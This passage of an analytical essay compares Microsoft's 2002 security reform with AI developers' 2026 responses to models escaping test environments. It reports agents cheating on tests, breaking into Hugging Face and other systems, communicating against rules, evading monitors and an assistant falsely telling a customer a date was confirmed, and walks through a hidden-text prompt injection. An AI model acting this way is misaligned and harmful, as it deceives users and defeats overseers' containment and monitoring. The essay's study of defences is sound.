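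Both sets of rules have already changed what companies publish. In May OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet them. The company says its older, voluntary framework is the foundation of its approach and goes beyond the law in places. The main effect on OpenAI so far may therefore be that it can no longer quietly drop its earlier commitments.

### Proposals for a federal power to stop

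The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress introduced two bills in summer 2026. The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* summarises both.

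The Frontier Act would close the gap left by controls on release by covering models that a company uses only internally. The Kill Switch Act would only require a means of stopping a model, which developers could not use on open-weight copies that others had already downloaded. Congress had passed neither bill by early December. If it does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

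Microsoft then proposed legislation of its own in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published on 8 December. The paper calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also asks Congress to create legal powers in advance so that officials could respond to a growing danger in steps, from demanding information, tests or safeguards to restricting a developer's computing power or placing a capability under public control. It wants cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train frontier models. The most powerful systems would need a tested "safety brake" outside the model that could pause or shut them down.

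Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wants Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027 and let the government halt the release of a model it considers too dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Smith would bar the private sector from building AI to break encryption and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the most advanced computing might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company like Microsoft. Goldman (2026), in *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*, calls Smith's plea the most urgent yet from a big technology company.

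Microsoft reformed itself in 2002 after a crisis and with little legal compulsion, yet it now argues that the AI industry should not wait for a crisis or rely on companies to restrain themselves. It saw firsthand how much damage came before its reform. But it also has a commercial stake in the outcome, since it sells computing power, develops its own models and has invested heavily in OpenAI. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses it of double standards and of trying to keep smaller rivals from catching up.

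### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue companies on behalf of the public without waiting for Congress to act, and several sued OpenAI in 2026. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

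Like the FTC in its 2002 Passport case, the states accuse a company of promising more safety than it delivered. They can use existing consumer protection laws, which often set a fine for each violation, so a company with millions of users in a state could owe a very large sum. A court order or settlement could also require specific changes to the product and outside checks on them, as the Passport order did.

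The suits press OpenAI over harm that business customers have little reason to complain about, including violence against people who never used ChatGPT. But they are slow and concern how a released chatbot affects its users. A state would need a different legal basis to sue over a model that escaped from a laboratory, because the escape would not have misled any consumers.

### Whether law can replace pressure from customers

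A law does not depend on buyers being able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and it can protect people who buy nothing. It can also change the developer's calculation. In the earlier example of an AI developer with revenue of $80 billion a year, a two-month halt cost $1 billion in wasted work (D) and $4 billion in lost business (L), and saved the developer $1 billion in expected harm (h). If a law required the halt, the threat of a fine would make obedience worthwhile when

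p × F > D + L − h

Here F is the fine for disobeying and p is the chance of having to pay it. The right-hand side is $4 billion, so at California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove 4,000 violations. A European-scale fine of 3% of revenue would be $2.4 billion, which is too little even if the developer were certain to pay it.

The power to keep a model off the market works better. A developer that ignored the halt could not sell the resulting model, so it would take no customers from rivals that had obeyed. Skipping the delay would save it $1 billion but expose it to $1 billion more in expected harm, so it would gain nothing, and even a small fine would make obeying the better choice. This strongly supports the power that Microsoft and the sponsors of the Frontier Act want, and is a reason to expect less from disclosure rules with modest fines. The example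 assumes that the law covers every serious competitor. If customers could turn to an exempt or foreign developer, the regulated companies would lose business by obeying and would have good reason to lobby against the law.

Some proposals would have developers pay private organisations to verify their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out that this rewards lenient grading. Weil suggests compulsory insurance instead. An advantage of Microsoft's plan is that government testers would not depend on developers for their income, but they would need staff and computers capable of examining models that change every two months.

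Laws can take decades to pass and take effect. The European Union adopted its first general law on the security of software and connected devices, the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2024, and most of its duties apply from December 2027, almost 26 years after Gates's memo. Governments have moved faster on AI. California passed its Act less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft's proposal to create powers before anyone needs them is a sensible response to delay, because officials can use an existing power much sooner than Congress can write a new one.

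The charge that regulation favours incumbents is partly right. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more sales, and rules for identifying cloud customers would burden small cloud companies more than Microsoft. But California exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, and Microsoft would limit compulsory testing to the "true frontier" and leave out open-weight models. Leaving out those models would protect small companies but reduce safety somewhat, since open-weight models have been only a few months behind the frontier. Not all large companies welcome regulation, either. SpaceX's AI business is suing to overturn California's AI transparency rules.

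Governments may also use their power against safety measures. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and two months later his administration tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers for refusing to drop two restrictions. An official with the power to halt dangerous models could delay one company's release until it accepted the military's terms, and approve a competitor's model that was no safer. Congress could make this harder by requiring published tests, written reasons and a quick appeal. The California ruling shows that a court will sometimes overrule the government in such a dispute, but the ruling took six months.

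## What the incidents of 2026 made AI developers stop and change

OpenAI paused training of its latest models twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and six days in the autumn, after its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. No court or regulator ordered the pauses. OpenAI kept selling its products throughout and released a new model during the autumn pause. Whether this amounts to a Trustworthy Computing moment depends on how much work stopped and on what became compulsory afterwards.

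### Why Microsoft could not ignore the worms

The worms of 2001 put pressure on Microsoft because the attacks kept coming, people could see the damage, Microsoft's own customers suffered much of it, and nobody doubted whose product was at fault.

AI incidents with all four features would put similar pressure on a developer. The 2026 incidents had only some of these features, yet OpenAI acted faster than Microsoft had. The Windows stand-down came more than six months after Code Red, while OpenAI began shutting down research work within days of discovering what its models had done.

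### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part. The models were trying to cheat on the test, a tendency that OpenAI's training may have strengthened.

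According to the Center for AI Safety, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

OpenAI missed several chances to act sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating with others in a way the company had not allowed, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, because the leaders handling the outage did not know how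 much the agents had been communicating. The alert of 19 July came about seven weeks after the first observation.

Months before the break-in, some OpenAI employees had also warned executives, including the company's president, Greg Brockman, that it was not properly monitoring its models during training. The New York Times reported the warnings, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Before 2002, Microsoft's response team similarly knew about flaws that the product groups would not fix.

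OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but may overstate the warning time, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. The evidence for what staff noticed in May and how OpenAI finally detected the intrusion therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

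### How far the problem spread

The break-in prompted Anthropic to check its records. It found that several Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during testing, the first time in April. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the pauses, says Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and blamed a mistake in how the test environment cut models off from the internet. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

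More cases at OpenAI followed. On 29 July the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had let its models onto the public internet. In September the Australian government said that OpenAI had taken 84 days to report a breach of its health-care system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent involved had reached individual patients' records. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

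Chen told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes belonged to one cluster in May and June, involving a few models and test procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. That may be true of the earlier cases, but on the day of the interview OpenAI published a report on a new escape, the first since it had taken preventive measures.

These incidents were at least as repetitive as the worms, but they were much harder to see. The owners of a computer infected by Nimda usually knew something was wrong, whereas two of the companies whose systems Claude entered did not. The public learned about most cases only because a developer searched its logs and reported what it found, so a developer that searches less thoroughly will look safer. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says that neither it nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting such misbehaviour. OpenAI had at first treated one episode,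 on a wiki, as another example of a tendency it had already documented.

Responsibility for the attacks was easier to trace than in 2001 in one respect. Microsoft could blame the people who wrote Code Red and Nimda, and could also point out that it had offered patches. No outsider directed the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI had nobody else to blame. However, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that was not for sale, so customers could not respond by refusing to buy it.

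Customers suffered almost none of the harm. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or interrupt its products. In another incident, however, OpenAI's models published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). Hugging Face lost some private data and four private code repositories. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

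OpenAI therefore had less to fear from its customers than Microsoft did. Governments applied some of the pressure that customers didn't. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, other states asked it to preserve documents, and the Senate began an investigation. But OpenAI had started shutting down research work before any of this. A company whose models can break into its research systems is in danger whether or not its customers complain, so OpenAI had its own reason to act.

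### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately halted research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model and moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

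OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring to more of its work. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold beyond the two weeks, until at least 26 August, while researchers used smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would behave as intended.

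*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development because of safety concerns. On another occasion, OpenAI had suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. That suspension affected the model's use rather than its training. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

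OpenAI says the changes came at "great cost" but has not given a figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the revenue OpenAI was approaching in November, $15 million is about two hours of sales. The estimate leaves out the delayed training runs and the new monitoring, so it cannot be compared directly with Microsoft's $100 million. OpenAI says the monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

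A better measure is the share of its resources that OpenAI diverted. Chen said that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing from training to safety work, including monitoring. Microsoft took about 41% of its product developers off new code for two months, which amounts to 0.8 months of work by the whole department. Crudely assuming that a share of computing counts the same as a share of staff, OpenAI would have to maintain its shift for 8 to 16 months, well into 2027, to give up as much as Microsoft did.

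### What the incident caused and what Astra caused

OpenAI had a reason to slow down in August besides the Hugging Face break-in, though many reports treated its measures that month as a response to the break-in. In early August, its tests suggested that Astra, a more capable model it was preparing for release, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

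OpenAI says Astra played no part in the break-in, although another model from the same family misused credentials in a separate test on 19 July. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had an interest in saying so, since following a plan looks better than reacting to an accident. Still, for most of the measures, the dates and contents make it possible to tell whether they were already planned or were a reaction to the break-in.

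The break-in led OpenAI to halt research work with tools immediately and quarantine the research model. It also appears to have led to the general rule that OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of Astra's possible rating, OpenAI delayed its release and applied the strictest security controls. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet those controls and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. A significant number of research jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August.

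OpenAI cites both the break-in and Astra as reasons for the two-week pause and the delay to its largest run, but nothing it has published shows how long it would have paused for either one alone. Its framework would have required it to slow Astra even without the break-in, and it would still have had to secure its research systems after the break-in if Astra had scored lower.

In 2026, OpenAI held back Astra, one of its most valuable models, under a framework it had first published in 2023. Microsoft had no comparable written standard that Windows had failed in 2002. But OpenAI controls its framework and can change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already revising the framework, and OpenAI says it intends to extend it. In February, Anthropic weakened a similar commitment to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities,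 according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got round its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI had become much faster at detecting problems since the spring, but its ability to stop a run had not improved as much.

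Five days later OpenAI suspended all training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. This was broader than the August pause, which had covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after the company said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

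On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The next day, according to Le Recul, OpenAI released another new model, which it rated "critical" for hacking ability.

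Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, much as the Windows teams had attacked their own product in 2002. The agents found unknown flaws in those environments, which OpenAI fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported it. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, and internal use of the models resumed the same day, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment training instead of restarting the one that had gone wrong.

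The pause lasted six days, starting on the day OpenAI announced it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, apparently counting from the escape. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could easily have believed that training was still paused.

Outsiders also had limited means of judging whether the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

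### The pauses and the stand-down compared

| | Microsoft, 2002 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | About 8,500 engineers working on Windows, followed by other product teams | Teams training and testing the latest models | Teams training, testing and using the most capable models |
| What stopped | Work on new features | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run and much work with Astra | All training, testing and use with tools of the most capable models |
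| How long | About two months | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run and some Astra work | Six days |
| What continued | Sales of existing products | ChatGPT, sales to businesses, product work and smaller training runs | ChatGPT, sales to businesses and the release of a new model |
| What became compulsory | The Security Development Lifecycle, two years later | Stronger isolation, and monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | Frontier training without internet access |

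Microsoft's halt lasted much longer and took a large part of its workforce off their usual work. OpenAI mainly stopped its computers, and it is unclear how many people changed what they were doing. But OpenAI had new compulsory rules within weeks, while Microsoft took two years. That comparison slightly favors OpenAI, because its rules mostly concern containing and monitoring a model, while the SDL covers every stage of making a product.

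OpenAI's pauses were also easier to end than Microsoft's. Each Windows team had its own measure of when the work was finished, and a developer had to sign off on every file. OpenAI said in September that it would restart when it was confident in its safeguards, but it alone judged when that was.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Other developers did not stop when OpenAI did. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, because Anthropic had just found its models inside three organisations' systems. But Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. If so, Anthropic also paused some of its work,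 though on a smaller scale than OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing models, sometimes to selected partners first, and OpenAI's position did not visibly suffer from its pause. If Mowshowitz is right about why Anthropic's growth slowed between July and September, OpenAI even gained some ground on Anthropic, its main rival, probably because customers kept receiving models that OpenAI had trained before the pause.

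The developers called for a slower pace in September, but no joint pause followed. According to TechSpot, Sam Altman's support for Dario Amodei's appeal helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The lawsuit may discourage other chief executives from coordinating. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

At the end of September, Trump and technology executives agreed on a framework under which AI companies would regulate themselves through controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and Elon Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

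### A turning point or one company's partial pause

There is a good case that OpenAI had its Trustworthy Computing moment in 2026. After a public crisis, it halted profitable research, moved staff and computing power to safety work, and imposed rules that researchers had to follow before resuming. Within weeks it stopped again over an escape that did far less damage than the one in July. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of a standard of behaviour, which is the kind of decision an effective safety check should produce. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, welcomed the August measures as costly and thought they would be more than words if OpenAI followed through.

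The first argument against calling this a Trustworthy Computing moment is that developers stopped little of their work. OpenAI's customers might not have noticed either of its pauses. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but not stopping, and Chen said a month later that OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier. "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot," he told MIT Technology Review. He said the pause was meant to set an industry norm, but no rival adopted it at the time.

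Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that OpenAI treats its models' behaviour as an ordinary engineering problem. Better isolation and monitoring would have limited the damage at Hugging Face, but they do not remove a model's tendency to cheat. OpenAI would partly dispute this, because it has also changed its training to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. Still, most of the rules it made compulsory in August concern containment, and Beijing Business Today reports that the September model escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

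Calling this a partial pause fits the evidence better, but a partial pause can still matter. Microsoft's reform also began with a partial halt, by the .NET team alone, which became the model for the Windows stand-down. OpenAI's pauses resemble the .NET halt more than the Windows stand-down. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pre-training run is the best sign so far that another developer may follow, and unlike OpenAI's pauses, it did not come straight after an escape.

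## Applying secure software development to AI systems

Most parts of an AI system are ordinary software, or data that a company can guard as it guards source code, so an AI developer could adopt much of the SDL without inventing new methods. Government agencies and technology companies have already described the changes the SDL needs. These changes protect a model from attackers but do much less about a model that misbehaves when nobody is attacking it, as the models that escaped from their tests in 2026 did.

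### The parts that are ordinary software

The serving code takes a user's request, checks who sent it, passes the text to the model and returns the answer. Programmers write it line by line, and it fails in the same ways as other software. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in an open-source library had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI could find and fix the faulty code, as Microsoft would have done with Windows.

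The training pipeline is the set of programs that collect data, train the model and save the results. It includes the closed environments in which a model practises using tools. The flaws OpenAI's agents found in such environments before the restart in October were coding flaws, the kind that the SDL's threat models, code reviews and tests are meant to find.

Anyone who alters a model's training data can alter the model, even though the data isn't code. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have tampered with 0.01% of a well-known collection of web images for $60, by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to. A checksum, a short value that changes whenever a file changes, would have exposed any image swapped after the collectors first saw it, but it could not have shown whether the original image was malicious.

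A model's trained weights are a file, and a thief who copies it has the whole model. Encryption and strict access limits suit weights as well as they suit source code.

Agents also need tools, which are programs that connect a model to email, files or databases. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the protocol. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws the firm made public, but many of the others were still unfixed in late November. Even a tool without bugs is dangerous if an agent can use it for more than its task requires. Security engineers have an old rule for this, least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job needs.

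### How four frameworks adapt the process

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general framework for secure software that largely overlaps with the SDL. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) extended the framework to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), which keeps its existing tasks, rewords a few and adds six.

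Three of the new tasks deal with data before training, a stage for which the SDL has no steps. The developer checks the data for signs of tampering, records its source or notes that the source is unknown, and adds hostile examples so that the model learns to withstand attacks. Two more tasks protect the stored data and the weights. Booth and colleagues recommend storing these separately and giving staff only indirect access to the weights, and suggest that developers consider barring all human access to them. They also recommend storing the reward model, which scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, separately from the model it trains, because an intruder who changed the scores could change what the model learns.

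The sixth task is to continuously monitor the environments where developers build and train models, and to send an alert when a model's activity passes a set level of risk. Booth and colleagues gave this high priority in July 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's staff saw an alert about suspicious activity and let the test continue. An alert helps only if someone is required to act on it, and each company decides for itself whether to require that.

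Several existing tasks also grow in scope. Developers should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a new source of data, and decide in advance when they would withdraw it or return to an earlier version. Weights are harder to audit than source code, because a developer can track every version of its code but cannot easily trace everything that shaped the weights' final values during training. Booth and colleagues advise companies to apply secure practices as far as they can and to document what those practices don't cover.

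NIST's AI additions to its Secure Software Development Framework address companies that train models, companies that build products on them and companies that buy the products. These companies can specify in their contracts who performs each task and how to prove it was done. The additions are voluntary and don't cover operating a system after release. Until January 2026, federal agencies had to collect signed statements from suppliers about the general framework, but not about the AI additions. The White House then let each agency decide whether to require the statements.

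Microsoft starts instead from the problem that AI systems mix instructions with data, which conventional software keeps apart. Unsafe input can arrive through prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, the model's memory or an update. Data poisoning can also create what amounts to a master key. In Microsoft's example, an attacker trains a face-recognition login to accept a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle, so anyone with the picture can get in.

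Microsoft lists six new areas of work, which fit the SDL's stages fairly well. Threat modelling for AI and the identities and permissions of agents belong to design. Protecting a model's memory belongs to implementation, and rules for publishing models belong to release. Better records of what a system is doing and a safe way to shut it down would help most in the response stage. Microsoft says its security office also uses the SDL to govern AI-assisted engineering.

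In its February account, Microsoft names these areas but gives few rules for them, and promises practical guidance later. It calls its approach a way of working rather than a checklist, because AI systems vary too much for mechanical rules. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't specify what requirements a product must meet before release.

Google published its Secure AI Framework in June 2023. Its main practical tool is a map of 15 risks, from data poisoning to model theft. The map shows where each risk enters a system and whether the model's maker or the company using the model should act. In 2025 Google added three principles for agents: they should have known human controllers, limited powers, and observable actions. Companies can assess themselves with a questionnaire, but nobody audits the answers.

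The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the fourth effort, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed its guidelines in November 2023. The guidelines cover design and development, as well as deployment and daily operation, which NIST's document leaves out. The UK followed with a code of practice in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026.

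The ETSI standard has 13 principles and sets separate duties for developers, system operators and those in charge of a system's data. It requires developers to treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. Unlike the SDL, it also covers the end of a system's life, when the owner must dispose of the data and the model safely. It states many duties as requirements, so an assessor can check whether a company meets them. But the standard is voluntary, and no regulator has to check compliance.

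| Framework | Main addition | Stage | Who acts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A (Booth and colleagues) | Checks on training data, protection of weights, monitoring of development | Before training, and throughout development | Model makers, product makers and buyers | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |
| Microsoft's SDL for AI | Agent permissions, memory protection, shutdown | Design to response | Microsoft's own teams | Microsoft |
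| Google's Secure AI Framework | A map of risks with an owner for each | Data collection to use | Model makers and users | The company itself |
| UK-led guidelines and ETSI standard | Secure operation, retesting after updates, safe disposal | Design to end of life | Developers, operators and data custodians | A buyer or assessor, if a company agrees |

Only Microsoft's version is part of a process that already requires a final review. A developer that adopted any of the others would still have to create such a review and give someone the power to block a release.

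### An email assistant from design to release

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads employees' email, summarises it and can send replies. The company starts with an open-weight model and trains it further on old correspondence, so it holds the weights itself.

The system's assets are the employees' mail, the old correspondence, the weights (which may have memorised parts of that correspondence) and the digital key that gives the assistant access to the mailboxes. The assistant's power to send messages in an employee's name is also an asset, because an attacker would want it. During design, the engineers trace how a message moves through the system and ask what an attacker could do at each point.

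| Threat | SDL stage that catches it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer leaves the mailbox key in the source code | Implementation | A scanner finds the key and blocks the change |
| An employee asks the assistant about a colleague's mail | Design | The mail server, not the model, checks every request against the employee's own permissions |
| A malformed attachment runs an attacker's code | Verification | Testers feed the program thousands of damaged files and fix what breaks |
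| An outsider's old messages teach the model something harmful | None in the original; NIST's data checks | Staff trace and filter the messages before training |
| An intruder replaces the weights with an altered copy | Release | The company signs the weights, and the server loads only signed files |
| A researcher finds a flaw in the mail connector after launch | Response | The company installs a fix, or switches the connector off until it has one |
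| An incoming email contains hidden instructions | None | The design can only limit the damage |

The last threat is prompt injection. An attacker emails what looks like an invoice but contains instructions in white text on a white background, directing the assistant to find the latest message about salaries and forward it to an outside address. When an employee in the personnel department asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the invoice, finds the salary message and forwards it to that address.

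The code worked correctly throughout. The key was valid, the employee was entitled to read the salary message, and sending mail is part of the assistant's job. A reviewer would find no line of code to correct, because the model receives the employee's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words, and its ability to tell them apart is learned and imperfect.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single email could make Copilot leak a company's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft blocked this attack and said it had harmed no customers, but the fix could not guarantee that Copilot would ignore instructions from future attackers.

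The company can add a filter that looks for hidden commands. If the filter stops 99% of attempts, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who sends 100 different versions of a command still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Ordinary code can do better by limiting the assistant's actions. One rule would require the employee's approval before any message leaves the company. It would stop this attack if the employee read the message, though someone who approves fifty messages a day may stop reading them. A stricter rule would prevent the assistant from sending anything after it had read mail from outside. That would block the attack completely, but the assistant could no longer answer customers, which may be the job the company wanted it for.

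The company must therefore decide how much residual risk (the risk left after all the safeguards) to accept. The SDL is still useful because its final review requires someone to make that decision before the assistant goes into use.

### The Cathedral intrusion

AI developers also depend on office software that they did not write. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, as part of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Yildirim (2026), summarising the Washington Post's reporting in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, writes that the agents got in through other suppliers' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, adds that some of those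 messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, and that neither the suppliers nor the flaws have become public.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, Anthropic then switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

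The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. It also says Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible. The 12 hours and the several days may both be accurate if Cathedral counted only the attempt that worked.

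Neither company is neutral. Cathedral sells security tools to the government, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, now head of security at the AI company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thinks the problem was real and that managing outside suppliers is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better.

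If Anthropic's account is right, its own software withstood days of attack, while software it had bought failed within hours. The weights also stayed out of reach, which is what NIST's advice on separating and restricting them is meant to achieve. But Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it touched, so this did not fully test that protection. Even without the weights, a rival or a foreign government might learn a good deal from staff's Slack discussions of unreleased models.

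The SDL would not have prevented the intrusion, because it covers the software a company writes. NIST's checks on suppliers mostly concern components that go into the product, so a personnel database may not be covered by either. Like Microsoft's customers in 2001, Anthropic was exposed by flaws in programs that only the vendor could fix. It could ask those vendors to follow the SDL, and it could limit each program's access.

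### When there is no attacker

The email assistant can also mislead a customer without a false invoice. An employee tells it to reassure a customer by noon that a late delivery is on its way. The supplier doesn't answer, so the assistant tells the customer that the supplier has confirmed the date. Nobody has broken in, and the assistant has used only the permissions it had. The company's records would show exactly what happened, but the only remedy in the table that would have prevented it is having an employee check the message before approving it.

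Booth and colleagues state that their framework covers only cybersecurity risk. Google's framework goes furthest beyond cybersecurity, because one of its 15 risks is "rogue actions", which include harmful actions an agent takes by accident. Its remedies for rogue actions are narrow permissions, human approval and good records. These limit what an agent with a bad tendency can do, but they don't remove the tendency from the model's weights.

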